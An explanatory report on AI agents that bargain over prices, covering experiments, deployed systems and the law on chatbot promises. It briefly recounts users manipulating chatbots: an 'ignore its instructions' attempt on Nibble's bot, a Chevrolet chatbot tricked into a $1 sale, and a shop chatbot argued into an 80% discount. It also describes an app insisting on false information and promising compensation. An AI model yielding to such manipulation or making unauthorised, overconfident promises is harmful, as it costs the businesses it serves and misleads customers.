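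In Anthropic's experiment, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. Vaccaro and colleagues found that instructions mattered a good deal, and differences in preparation may explain why. Their participants tested and revised their prompts over several days, whereas Anthropic's employees spent less than ten minutes in an interview, and "negotiate hard" is a fairly crude instruction. With only 69 people, Anthropic could also have missed a modest effect.

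### Do newer and trained models solve the problem?

A dealership manager might reasonably object that most of these failures come from old or small models. The flagship models in Liang and Xu's study made no loss-making deals when they bargained with themselves, and Opus clearly beat Haiku. Results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are weak evidence of how the models a company could buy today would perform.

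A company could also train a model specifically to bargain. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, did this for a seller with one product and several possible buyers, each with a secret budget. The seller can't send enough messages to bargain fully with every buyer, so it has to find out who might pay most. Liu and colleagues found that general-purpose models tend to focus too much on the highest early bid. They think this is partly because models become agreeable in training, where human raters reward politeness and cooperation.

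To address this, Liu and colleagues had the model practise negotiating and scored it on money. After each round of negotiations, a program calculates the surplus the seller obtained and adjusts the model towards whatever earned more. The seller loses points if it agrees to a price below its secret minimum. This avoids part of the marking problem because nobody has to specify the right price for each conversation, only that $900 is better than $850. Liu and colleagues report that the trained seller learned to open high and probe buyers for their limits, and that it earned substantially more than leading general models, even against buyers with unfamiliar budgets and bargaining styles.

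That is good evidence that training can correct much of the softness. It's weaker evidence about how a trained model would handle customers who cheat, because the buyers didn't study the seller's habits or pass on what had worked. The penalty also discourages the model from going below the minimum without preventing it, so a company would still want a separate check.

Newer general models don't always price better. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 11 recent models competed against three simple programs to sell to 24 simulated customers with hidden tastes. The models submitted sealed offers, with no haggling, and couldn't bid below cost. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most, $2,976, while its successor, Opus 4.7, earned $1,492 at best. Thompson sampling, a decades-old statistical method, earned $1,426. Opus 4.6 won 68% of its auctions, compared with 78%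 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but made more money because it charged more when it won.

Even Opus 4.6 earned less than a third of the maximum possible profit. That maximum is a harsh standard, since it assumes a seller who knows every customer's tastes and the exact price needed to beat each rival. A human merchant wouldn't come close to it either, though Ahmed and colleagues don't report how one would do. The ranking of the models is more informative, because it suggests that a company can't assume its agent will earn more after every upgrade.

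As AI improves, customers get better assistants too. A passenger's better assistant doesn't make a flight change harder for the airline, so the airline keeps the full benefit of a better booking agent. In bargaining, the customer's assistant and the dealer's agent compete for the same $150. If both improve, the dealer may make fewer blunders without getting a larger share.

### Good averages and rare losses

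Suppose a motorcycle dealer tests a new agent and finds that it sells motorcycles for $880 on average, while salespeople get $870. (These figures are invented.) The agent looks better by $10 a sale. Then a customer discovers a story that gets the agent to sell a motorcycle for $300, and tells others. If one in 58 buyers uses the story, the dealer's gain is gone.

If software enforces an $800 floor, the same story costs the dealer $80 instead of $580, and the agent does worse than the salespeople only if more than one buyer in eight uses it. If the agent also saved $20 of staff time per sale, that threshold would rise to three in eight. As long as the software works, the floor prevents the rare, very large loss on a single sale. But it doesn't stop $800 from gradually becoming the normal price, which the dealer should probably worry about more.

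We can learn little from the experiments about how fast such a story would spread. Most of them measure average results against opponents that bargain in good faith or by fixed rules. In Liang and Xu's tests, the three flagship models made no loss-making deals in 720 negotiations, but by the rule of thumb for error-free trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. When these models bargained with each other, they made three such deals in 1,440 negotiations, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

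More trials of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but only for opponents who behave like those in the trial. To learn how the agent handles other opponents, a dealer would have to pay people to try to cheat it and let them keep what they won. Small prizes may not be enough, since Anthropic's employees apparently lost interest in discounts when the prize was a snack.

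## Where software already bargains over price

Software already haggles with shoppers and suppliers for real money. In the systems whose design is at least partly public, the company or seller sets a limit in advance. In at least one of these systems, and probably two, ordinary code also picks the price, while the language model mostly handles the conversation.

### FishBargain

Xianyu is a Chinese marketplace, owned by Alibaba, where individuals sell second-hand goods. Buyers there usually haggle, often while the seller is busy. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that Alibaba built to answer for the seller.

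Suppose the $1,000 motorcycle from the earlier example is on Xianyu, the seller won't go below $800, and a buyer writes, "How about 25% off?" The system's price extractor works out that this means $750. It has to write out the calculation because language models are unreliable at following prices through a chat. The policy planner, a language model instructed to consider how the buyer might respond, picks one of seven moves, such as making a counter-offer, refusing to go lower or closing the deal. The system also chooses at random among seven ways of talking, including praising the product's quality, joking and warning that it may sell soon.

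If the move requires a price, ordinary code picks one at random, say $900, between two bounds that depend on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest price. The third part, another language model, then writes a message that includes that price.

The code doesn't cover everything. The planner can decide to close the deal, and Kong and colleagues don't describe a check that the buyer's offer has reached $800 by then. The agent can also offer gifts, free delivery or after-sales service, but it isn't clear how it would determine whether the seller is willing to provide them.

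The researchers collected 11,130 real conversations from Xianyu and compared the full system with a plain language model. GPT-4o judged whether each test conversation ended in a deal and at what price. The full system raised the success rate from 55.3% to 69.3%. The price extractor alone raised it to 68.2%, while no single part of the planner raised it above 61%. Most of the improvement therefore came from understanding what the buyer had offered, a task that involves little strategy.

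Prices also improved for the seller, if the paper's formula is right. It measures the final price as a percentage of the way from the seller's minimum to the asking price, and the average rose from about 5% to 15%. For the motorcycle, that would be an increase from $810 to $831. The paper's text says a higher figure is better for the buyer, but the formula implies the opposite. By the formula, even the full system sold fairly close to the minimum.

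Kong and colleagues write that thousands of Xianyu sellers had tested FishBargain, but they don't report those sellers' sales, and they say the project has only just started. Alibaba also risks less than a car dealer would, because the seller rather than the platform loses money on a bad price.

### Nibble

Nibble, a British start-up founded in 2020, brought haggling to ordinary online shops. One customer, the furniture retailer Industry West, told Digital Commerce 360, apparently in 2023, that it had put a "Negotiate Price" button on 70 to 80% of its products. It set the largest discount the bot could give on each. When a shopper and the bot agree on a price, the software creates a discount code for that shopper that expires within 48 hours. The discount comes from the code, whatever the bot may have written in the chat.

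Of the shoppers who started to haggle, 28% agreed on a price, and 11% of those bought something, so about 3% of hagglers made a purchase. The average agreed discount was below the 20% that Industry West already gave new customers in return for an email address.

These are among the few results that come from a company using a bargaining bot rather than from the bot's vendor. But Industry West had no comparison group, so some of the 31 might have paid full price anyway. Others might have used the 20% code, in which case the bot saved the shop money. The bot also accounted only for the percentage discount, not the product's profit margin.

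Nibble takes 2% of each sale it brings in, so it has less reason than the shop to hold out for a high price. An extra £50 discount on a mattress reduces Nibble's commission by only £1.

The bot seems hard to trick. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate*, reports that George McGowan, a software engineer in London, told it to ignore its instructions and sell him a £940 mattress for £500. It refused, and he settled for £870. Others tried too, and Nibble's co-founder said none had succeeded. One determined haggler reported a best price of £862.

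A likely reason is that the language model can't change the price. According to *Nibble Technology* (Atanaschev, 2024), a post to an online group apparently copied from the company's website, algorithms and prewritten text handle the negotiation itself, and the model takes no part in it. A repost is a poor source, but it fits the statement by Nibble's chief executive, Rosie Bailey, to Digital Commerce 360 that the company uses generative AI only "in specific places".

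McGowan expected people to start sharing guides to getting the best price. If £862 was close to the shop's limit, a guide would have saved him only about £8 more. The shop would lose more on shoppers who, without a guide, would have stopped at £900 or never asked.

Nibble had more than 200 sellers as customers in July 2024, and Digital Commerce 360 had earlier put the number at about 300. The company seems to have changed markets since then. Nibble's *How BT Sourced Built a Procurement Garage* (2026) presents it as a service for the purchasing departments of large companies and claims more than 2 million negotiations. Nibble still offered its shop bot through Adobe's marketplace in April 2026, but a month later its plug-in for WooCommerce, widely used software for online shops, carried a warning that it might no longer be maintained. Haggling with shoppers may have earned too little, or large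 companies may pay better.

### Purchasing and freight

In purchasing, the company that uses the agent is the buyer. Pactum was selling software that negotiates with suppliers by 2021 (Fortune, 2021), more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The software was aimed at contracts too small to get much attention from a big company's negotiators. In 2023, Pactum said it had helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at the same time and save 3% on average, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*.

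A Pactum customer sets the goal and limits once, and the agents then negotiate with every supplier on the list. Pactum says it now has more than 50 large customers, and that one of them, the manufacturer Honeywell, has run over 2,500 negotiations without human involvement and improved its payment terms by 10%. Payment terms determine how long the buyer may wait before paying, not the price, so if the 10% refers to days, a company that used to pay after 60 days now pays after 66. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) notes that, according to Pactum's website, Walmart has also used the company's bots to extend payment terms.

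Suppliers have fewer chances to exploit an agent than shoppers do. Walmart knows who they are, so they can't come back under different names. They also want to keep Walmart as a customer. If the talks fail, Walmart will often be no worse off, because it probably wouldn't have negotiated with such a small supplier otherwise.

The evidence from freight is thinner, so it's hard to tell how well agents bargain over freight rates. Numeo's telephone agent negotiates with brokers over the rate for a load. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) names the shipping company Maersk among those that use AI for supplier deals, but doesn't say whether these deals concern carriers' rates or other purchases, such as office supplies.

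Software bargains over larger contracts less often. In an interview with Procurement Magazine (2026), Pactum accepted that major contracts and strategic suppliers still need human judgement. But Vertice (2026), which sells purchasing software, launched an agent called Ana with "no ceiling on contract value". Vertice says Ana has completed more than 4,000 negotiations over software, covering $500 million of spending (roughly $125,000 per negotiation), and saved 18% on average. Customers can let Ana work alone or review each round themselves, and Vertice doesn't say in its announcement how many of the large contracts a human reviewed.

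### What the exceptions have in common

One explanation is that companies let software bargain when three conditions hold: code enforces a limit, the stakes are small or both sides are businesses, and people expect to haggle. The table compares five cases, including the voice bot of Spinny, an Indian used-car company.

| Agent | Who bargains with whom | Sum involved | Limit on price | Is haggling usual? |
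|---|---|---|---|---|
| FishBargain | Private seller with private buyer | Price of a second-hand item | Seller's lowest price | Yes |
| Nibble | Shop with shopper | £940 in the mattress example | Shop's maximum discount | Rarely online |
| Pactum | Large company with supplier | Mostly small contracts | Set by the company | Yes |
| Ana | Company with software supplier | About $125,000 on average | Not stated | Yes |
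| Spinny's bot | Used-car company with private seller | Price of a used car | Not stated | Yes |

A limit fixed in advance best explains where companies let software bargain, since all three systems with a known design have one. It helps if customers expect to haggle, but this doesn't seem necessary. Furniture shops sometimes negotiate in person, but few people would think of haggling with a mattress website.

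Spinny doesn't meet the condition about stakes, because a car is a large purchase and the other party was a private individual, though the only evidence is that customer's account. Ana meets the condition, since both sides are businesses, but it shows that a contract's value is a poor measure of what the agent puts at risk. Suppose a supplier asks $125,000 to renew a software licence and the company would have paid it. An agent that isn't allowed to agree to more can hardly make the price worse, though it could still accept bad terms or annoy the supplier.

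Car dealerships are a bigger problem for this explanation. Their customers expect to haggle, and a dealer could set a minimum price in code, yet Devin Daly of Impel said that virtually all dealerships leave price negotiations to salespeople. The stakes are higher than for a mattress, but it probably matters more who would bargain if the software didn't. FishBargain answers for a seller who is away, and Pactum negotiates with suppliers whom nobody would have called. Vertice says that one in seven software contracts renews without anyone checking it. A car dealer's salespeople will meet the buyer anyway, so an agent that haggles saves little and puts the margin at risk. This is an inference from a handful of cases, and Spinny may not fit it, since an employee could presumably have made the call.

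### Customers who send their own agents

Customers have also begun to use software to bargain with companies. Pine sells an AI assistant that telephones companies to negotiate its users' bills. Pine's *When Companies Refuse to Talk to Your AI* (2026) claims that some companies train staff to recognise AI callers and hang up, and that the telecoms companies T-Mobile, AT&T and Verizon do this most often. Pine offers no evidence, though it has little to gain from saying that its product sometimes doesn't work. It suggests that customers take an AI-written script to a shop instead and, if that fails, try again later, because employees differ in attitude and in how much they are allowed to concede. Software could try again far more often than a person is likely to.

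Insurers reportedly face something similar over written-off cars. When a car isn't worth repairing, the insurer pays its market value, and if that is less than the outstanding loan, the borrower still owes the difference. The lender would rather get a larger payout than pursue the borrower for the rest. According to AI Productivity's *AI Bots Are Negotiating Insurance Claims Now, With Nobody to Correct Them*, some car lenders now use bots to dispute these valuations by email and telephone. The bots may cite out-of-date prices or sales of cars with different equipment, and the insurer's employee has to check every example. The article names no lender and gives no figures, so this is only a claim. But the imbalance it describes is plausible, because producing another argument takes the lender almost no effort, while checking it takes an employee's time.

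United Airlines went further than hanging up and, on 11 November 2026, banned outside AI agents from booking, changing or managing its tickets without permission. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reports that the ban applies even if the passenger supervises the agent or books through a travel agency. United says it will cancel such bookings without notice, and it hasn't yet authorised any outside agent. Small (2026), in *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights*, writes that agents may still browse United's website to compare fares, but the airline's terms require permission for that too. Passengers can use AI to plan a trip as long as it stays off United's website and app.

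United gave security and regulation as its reasons. A passenger who shares her password with an assistant may expose personal data, and the assistant could buy the wrong ticket or spend her frequent-flyer miles. At check-in, a person has to confirm that the bags contain no explosives. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, also said he didn't want to create "another middleman". Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told CBS News that United surely also wants to avoid paying for a flood of automated flight searches. JetBlue's president has said airlines worry that AI intermediaries will eventually ask for a share of the money, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents*.

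Airlines don't normally haggle, but an AI agent can still get a lower fare by waiting for the price to drop. Afar reports that some tools track the fare after a customer has booked and alert her when it falls, so she can cancel and rebook for a refund or credit. An agent with permission to rebook could do this for every passenger whose ticket allows it.

Other airlines have been more welcoming. Delta supports some assistants if they can prove their identity, but holds passengers responsible for the bookings, according to news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung*. American says some AI tools can already help with purchases, though it monitors automated traffic and may block it. Southwest lets people search for flights inside ChatGPT, but they pay on Southwest's website.

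So far these policies affect few customers. etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026) reports that Uber handled about 320 million rides and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and that agents placed 500 of the food orders and booked four of the rides. That is about one in 635,000. Uber's chief executive said that booking a ride in the app takes only 50 seconds on average, so an agent can't save much time. Xataka's *De unos 320 millones de viajes y pedidos de Uber* argues that agents make more sense for chores such as cancelling a subscription or fighting bureaucracy. If that's right, customers will want agents most for the conversations where companies now benefit when customers give up.

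### Does tireless haggling make companies more willing to bargain?

Many concessions are affordable only because most customers don't ask for them. Suppose a phone company has 100,000 customers who pay $80 a month, and it gives $20 off to anyone who complains for long enough. If 5% of customers do, the discounts cost $100,000 a month. If half of them have an assistant that complains for them, the cost rises to $1 million. For the same amount, the company could charge everyone $70, refuse to negotiate and save the cost of answering the calls, though it might lose some of the customers who had been paying $60.

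The company could also let its own software answer the assistants. That would cost little per conversation, but the largest discount would soon become the normal one, as with the motorcycle dealer's $800 floor. The company could prevent this by giving each account one final offer a year, but that would leave little to bargain over. Assistants that can haggle indefinitely will therefore probably make companies less willing to bargain with consumers.

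Between businesses the effect seems to be the opposite, because cheaper negotiation leads companies to bargain over contracts they used to ignore. Bargaining power partly explains the difference. Activant Capital, an investment firm, expects that how much suppliers resist buyers' agents will depend on how replaceable the suppliers are. A small supplier can't easily refuse to deal with Walmart's agent, whereas a phone company that hangs up on a customer's assistant loses at most one customer.

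## When a chatbot's unauthorised promise binds the company

A company that refuses to bargain may still have a chatbot that promises a price nobody at the company chose. Whether the company must keep that promise depends mostly on old rules about contracts and careless statements, which judges have rarely applied to customer-service chatbots. Of four cases that reached the news, only one led to a ruling.

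### Four promises and how they ended

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its bereavement page, which the chatbot's message had linked to, ruled out claims after travel.

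Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

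The case is famous but carries little legal weight. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) relies on it for a headline about courts, but it isn't a court decision, as Business Law Today concedes. Rivers decided it on the documents, without an oral hearing. In a message to a lawyers' mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. In *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha think South African courts might adopt its reasoning but don't have to.

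Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The step may be even smaller, because the chatbot may well have been scripted. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT came out.

In 2023 a user tricked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot, as a joke, into agreeing to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. No sale or lawsuit seems to have followed, but the story became a standard warning, and Jalopnik brought it up again when writing about BMW Toronto.

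The only evidence for the British shop's case is a Reddit post its owner wrote in February 2026 to ask for legal advice. According to Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*, a customer persuaded the chatbot to give 25% off, negotiated up to 80% and then ordered goods for more than £8,000. If that was the price before the discount, the customer expected to pay about £1,600. The owner said he would lose thousands on materials alone. When he tried to cancel, the customer threatened small-claims court action and gave him three days to respond.

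Hinojosa adds in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the chatbot, and that the checkout rejected the code it had made up. The customer paid a deposit anyway and typed the code into the order's comments. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code wasn't valid. There is no sign that the customer sued.

BMW Toronto's case is better documented, because the customer showed his text messages to CBC News. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) relays the broadcaster's report. Zack Giacomelli faced a large repair bill on his 2021 BMW and asked the dealer to buy it back. The dealer's chatbot, Quinn, texted him an offer of C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. A salesperson then called to say that Quinn was a chatbot, that the offer was an error and that the dealer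 would pay at most C$20,000.

The dealer reinstated the offer after CBC contacted it. The sales manager said the chatbot had mistaken the loan balance for the price because of an employee's miscommunication. He said only people would present buy-back offers from then on. The dealer gave in to a reporter's call and no judge considered the case, although Edelstein's headline described the dealer as "forced to pay".

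| Case | Promise | Outcome | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Bereavement fare after travel | Tribunal ordered C$812.02 | Small-claims ruling that other courts needn't follow |
| Chevrolet dealer | Tahoe for $1 | No known sale | None |
| British shop | 80% off an order of over £8,000 | Owner cancelled and refunded the deposit | None, and only the owner's account |
| BMW Toronto | C$27,162.79 for a used car | Dealer honoured the offer after CBC called | None |

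### Offer and acceptance

A contract needs an offer, which is a definite proposal that the maker intends to be bound by, and an acceptance of the same terms. In English and Canadian law, a price on a website is usually only an invitation to customers to make an offer, which the shop can refuse. A text message that names a sum for a particular car comes much closer to an offer.

But Giacomelli responded to Quinn's offer by asking for more, C$28,500 according to Jalopnik and C$28,000 according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. Under a rule that goes back to the English case of Hyde v Wrench (1840), a counteroffer ends the original offer. The seller in that case offered a farm for £1,000 and refused the buyer's counteroffer of £950. The buyer then tried to accept the £1,000 offer, but it was too late. So Giacomelli may have lost his right to the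 C$27,162.79 when he asked for more.

However, Quinn replied that the higher figure seemed reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, then suggested locking the deal in at 3:30 that afternoon. A lawyer CBC consulted thought it reasonable to believe that an agreement was in place. The dealer could have answered that the two sides had agreed only on an appointment, because the team hadn't decided yet. The Miami Herald reports that Giacomelli accepted the offer, which would have made his case much stronger. That may refer to what happened later, since Carscoops writes that he accepted as soon as the dealer reinstated the offer.

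The British customer did place an order, but only after the checkout had rejected the code. The owner could argue that the note in the comments was a request for 80% off, which he was free to turn down. The customer would say that the chatbot had made an offer and the order accepted it. A judge would also look at the shop's terms, since many online shops accept an order only when they confirm or dispatch it.

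### Apparent authority

Suppose a car dealer lets a salesman give up to 10% off, and he gives a customer 20%. He has no actual authority to do this, but the customer doesn't know his limit. Under the rule of apparent authority, the dealer is bound if its own words or conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the salesman could agree the price. The dealer can create that belief by giving him a desk, a title and the job of selling cars, but the salesman can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

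Hinojosa argues that a company does the same for a chatbot by giving it company branding and an official customer-service role. She adds that the company is better able than the customer to prevent mistakes. Her argument is persuasive, but it is an opinion. A technical objection is that an agent in law is normally a person or a company, and a chatbot is neither.

A judge can avoid the objection by treating the chatbot's messages as the company's own, as Rivers did with Air Canada's. The judge then asks what a reasonable customer would have taken the company to mean, which often leads to the same result. Tanya Walker, a Toronto lawyer, told CBC that "a bot is just like an employee", so the company is responsible for its mistakes.

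A Chinese court, by contrast, found the provider of a general-purpose AI app not liable. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes how the app gave a user, Mr Liang, wrong information about a university campus, insisted that the information was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The app also suggested that he go to the Hangzhou Internet Court, where he claimed 9,999 yuan.

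The court held in December 2025 that the promise didn't bind the company that ran the app. (The lawyer Ivy Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, dates the ruling to January 2026.) The court reasoned that AI can't form a legal intention of its own, that the app wasn't the company's agent or messenger, and that Mr Liang couldn't reasonably rely on such a statement. Neither side appealed.

This ruling probably protects a car dealer less than it seems to. The app answered questions on every subject, and nobody would expect its maker to guarantee its answers about a campus. Quinn, by contrast, discussed one car on behalf of a dealer that buys cars. The Chinese court also noted the lack of evidence that the company had used the app to convey a specific intention of its own, whereas a dealer that uses a chatbot to pass on buy-back offers does convey one.

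BMW Toronto's explanation that Quinn could only relay offers from staff therefore wouldn't have helped the company much, because it concerns Quinn's actual authority, which Giacomelli couldn't check. If people normally set the figures, he had more reason to take this one seriously. Carscoops also reports that Quinn never identified itself as AI. Apparent authority is weaker in the British case. A customer who needs an hour to talk a chatbot up from 25% to 80% has reason to doubt that the owner would agree, and the rejected code should have added to that doubt.

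A company that openly lets its chatbot haggle gives up part of this defence, because it can hardly claim that nobody should have believed the chatbot could agree a price. It can still tell customers that there is a limit to what the chatbot can agree.

### Why a believable offer is more dangerous than an absurd one

Even if a chatbot had authority to offer a price and the customer accepted it, he generally can't hold the company to that price if he knew it was a mistake. In some countries it is enough that he should have known. In the English case of Hartog v Colin & Shields (1939), sellers mistakenly quoted hare skins by the pound instead of by the piece, which made them far cheaper than usual. The court held that there was no contract because the buyer must have noticed the mistake. Singapore's courts reached the same result after an online shop listed S$3,854 laser printers at S$66 and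 a few buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them.

The $1 Tahoe would be an easy case under this rule, since the user knew that no dealer sells a new SUV for a dollar. The British customer would have a slightly stronger case, because shops do sometimes sell at 80% off. But they don't usually do so on an order made from costly materials, and they don't do so because a customer argued for an hour. A judge would probably find that this customer knew the owner hadn't agreed to the discount.

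Giacomelli would probably have won on this point. Quinn's offer was about 36% above what the dealer said it would pay, which is high but not absurd for a used car. The exact match with his loan had an innocent explanation at the time, even if it might look suspicious in hindsight, because the deal would clear his debt with nothing left over for either side. He also asked for more, which people rarely do when they think the other side has already offered too much by mistake.

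The absurd promise may therefore cost the company very little. Suppose a dealer's chatbot agrees to sell a $60,000 SUV for $1, and a court would enforce the deal with a probability of 1%. The expected loss is about $600. If the chatbot overpays for a used car by $7,000 and the chance is 50%, the expected loss is $3,500. (Both probabilities are invented.)

Absurd promises also attract attention. Somebody posts the conversation online, and the dealer switches the chatbot off the same day. A seller who receives $7,000 too much just completes the sale, so a chatbot could repeat that mistake for months.

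Software also catches absurd offers more easily than less extreme ones. A rule that blocked any figure more than 50% away from the dealer's own valuation would stop the Tahoe offer and the 80% discount but let the C$27,162.79 offer through. A tighter rule would catch that offer if the valuation was in the system and the rule checked what the chatbot wrote as well as what it did.

Dealers are used to mistakes of this size. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) points out that used-car managers also overpay for cars, but it still recommends that a person approve any binding purchase offer an AI agent makes.

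The rule on mistakes depends on what somebody knew, so it gets harder to apply when the customer also uses an AI agent. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at roughly 250 times the market price. The majority asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the winning side's software, found that he hadn't been trying to exploit a mistake, and let the trades stand. That software followed fixed rules, whereas a language model can respond to a suspicious price in ways its developer never considered, so the same test may not be useful.

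### Careless statements

Moffatt won without proving that the chatbot had made a contract. Rivers applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, which lets a person claim for a loss caused by relying on a careless statement. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and caused a loss. An Air Canada employee had admitted in an email that the chatbot used "misleading words".

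Damages for breach of contract give the customer the value of what the company promised. Damages for misstatement are supposed to put him where he would have been without the false statement, which can be worth much less. Moffatt still received close to what he would have if Air Canada had kept its chatbot's promise, because Rivers compared the fares paid with the bereavement fare of about C$380 each way before taxes and fees.

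Giacomelli would have gained little from this rule. The salesperson called moments after the chat, before he had much time to act on the offer, and damages for misstatement don't normally cover a lost bargain. He would have had a better claim if the dealer had waited a week and he had meanwhile turned down C$24,000 from another buyer. The British customer got the deposit back, so had no obvious loss either. Correcting a false promise quickly protects a company against this kind of claim, but it doesn't undo a contract the customer has already accepted.

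English law seems to be moving in a similar direction. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published a statement on liability for accidental harm from AI. The taskforce concluded that a company may be liable for a chatbot's misstatement if it can be said to have adopted, authorised or held out what the chatbot wrote, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. A shop that puts a chatbot on its own website to answer customers seems to meet that condition.

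Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, which discusses an earlier draft of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) legal statement, says that whether a chatbot's promise binds the company depends largely on the facts. These include whether the reply was preset, whether it was clear that the customer was talking to a chatbot, and whether the chatbot was well known to hallucinate. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement is guidance and doesn't bind judges.

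### Contracts made by electronic agents

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, software acting as an "electronic agent" can form a contract with a person or another electronic agent even if no human reviewed the deal. Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act of 2000 has a similar rule, so BMW Toronto couldn't have avoided being bound merely because no employee had seen Quinn's message.

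Under these laws, a court in Ontario would still have to decide whether Giacomelli's counteroffer ended the original offer, and whether he should have noticed the mistake. Both laws usually let a customer who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's software get out of the deal if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The customer must report the mistake promptly and not keep any benefit. Neither law has a matching rule for a company whose software makes the mistake.

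Britain has no general law of this kind, so the shop owner's case would depend on ordinary contract law. The taskforce's statement doesn't help him much, because the draft did not cover contract formation, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*.

### Disclaimers and regulators

The obvious remedy is to warn customers that the chatbot may be wrong. Air Canada claimed that its tariff's terms protected it but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers didn't decide whether they would have protected the airline. In an online thread, a lawyer wondered whether Air Canada meant an "entire agreement" clause, under which the written contract replaces anything said beforehand. He also asked whether such a clause would hold against a consumer in Canada.

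Rivers did reject a related defence, that Moffatt could have found the right information on Air Canada's bereavement page. He replied that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. In June 2026 a Munich court rejected much the same argument from Google, in a case about false statements rather than promises. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), Google's AI summaries had linked two publishers to scams, and Google said that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court held Google directly liable for the summaries as its own statements.

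Warnings worked better in Hangzhou, where the company had put them on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat itself. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* also lists disclaimers, good records and human oversight among the practical safeguards for companies in England. Hinojosa would give disclaimers little effect, because otherwise a company could present a chatbot as its official voice and then disown whatever it wrote.

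The wording and position of a notice probably matter a good deal. A customer who reads "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a page can't know which statements to doubt. "This chat can't agree prices", placed next to the box where the customer types, is much better evidence that he had no reason to rely on a discount. That evidence would be weaker if the chatbot then produced a discount code. Consumer law also limits what a notice can do, since in Britain an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer.

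Regulators don't accept AI as an excuse either. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says companies are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Companies can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance also covers when to tell people they are dealing with AI, and asks companies to test and monitor their agents and fix problems quickly.

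A chatbot's promise does not always create a contract. The owner of the British shop may have been free to cancel one order, but he could be breaking consumer law if his chatbot regularly offered discounts that he then refused to honour.

### Who pays when an agent books the wrong trip

A wrong booking leaves less doubt that a contract exists, because the airline has already taken the money and issued a ticket. The dispute is about who caused the mistake. There seems to be no published ruling on a booking that a language-model agent got wrong, so lawyers' opinions are the best available guide.

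If the passenger from the earlier example asks the airline's agent for Friday and it books Saturday without showing her the date, the airline has made the mistake and should normally put it right. If the agent shows her "Saturday" and she presses "confirm", the airline has a much better defence. In *AI Concierge Services*, Morgan Lewis expects companies to resist claims from travellers who approved an accurate confirmation without reading it. The firm recommends that an agent ask travellers to confirm the destination, dates, number of people, total price and cancellation terms before it makes a non-refundable booking. Ontario law requires that customers have a chance to correct errors, which this step also gives them.

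The loss is harder to allocate when several companies are involved. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a traveller who is flying to Rome and asks for a hotel in Naples, but gets one in Naples, Florida. The hotel may blame the booking platform, the platform may blame the company that supplied the AI, and that company may say the request was ambiguous. Contracts between these companies can settle which of them pays, but the traveller still needs to know which one to ask for a refund. Terms stating that the AI is nobody's agent are relevant but may not settle who is liable, especially if the service is advertised as a hands-free booking assistant.

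The refund may also be less than the loss. If the hotel cost $200 and a last-minute replacement costs $600, a full refund still leaves the traveller $400 worse off than she had planned. Terms of use often limit the company's liability to the price of its service, though the law may not always allow this.

If the traveller used her own assistant, she will probably bear the loss at first, because she gave it permission to book and the airline had no reason to suspect that she wanted a different day. Delta's policy of holding passengers responsible for what their assistants book is consistent with this. She could try to recover the money from the assistant's maker, subject to its terms.

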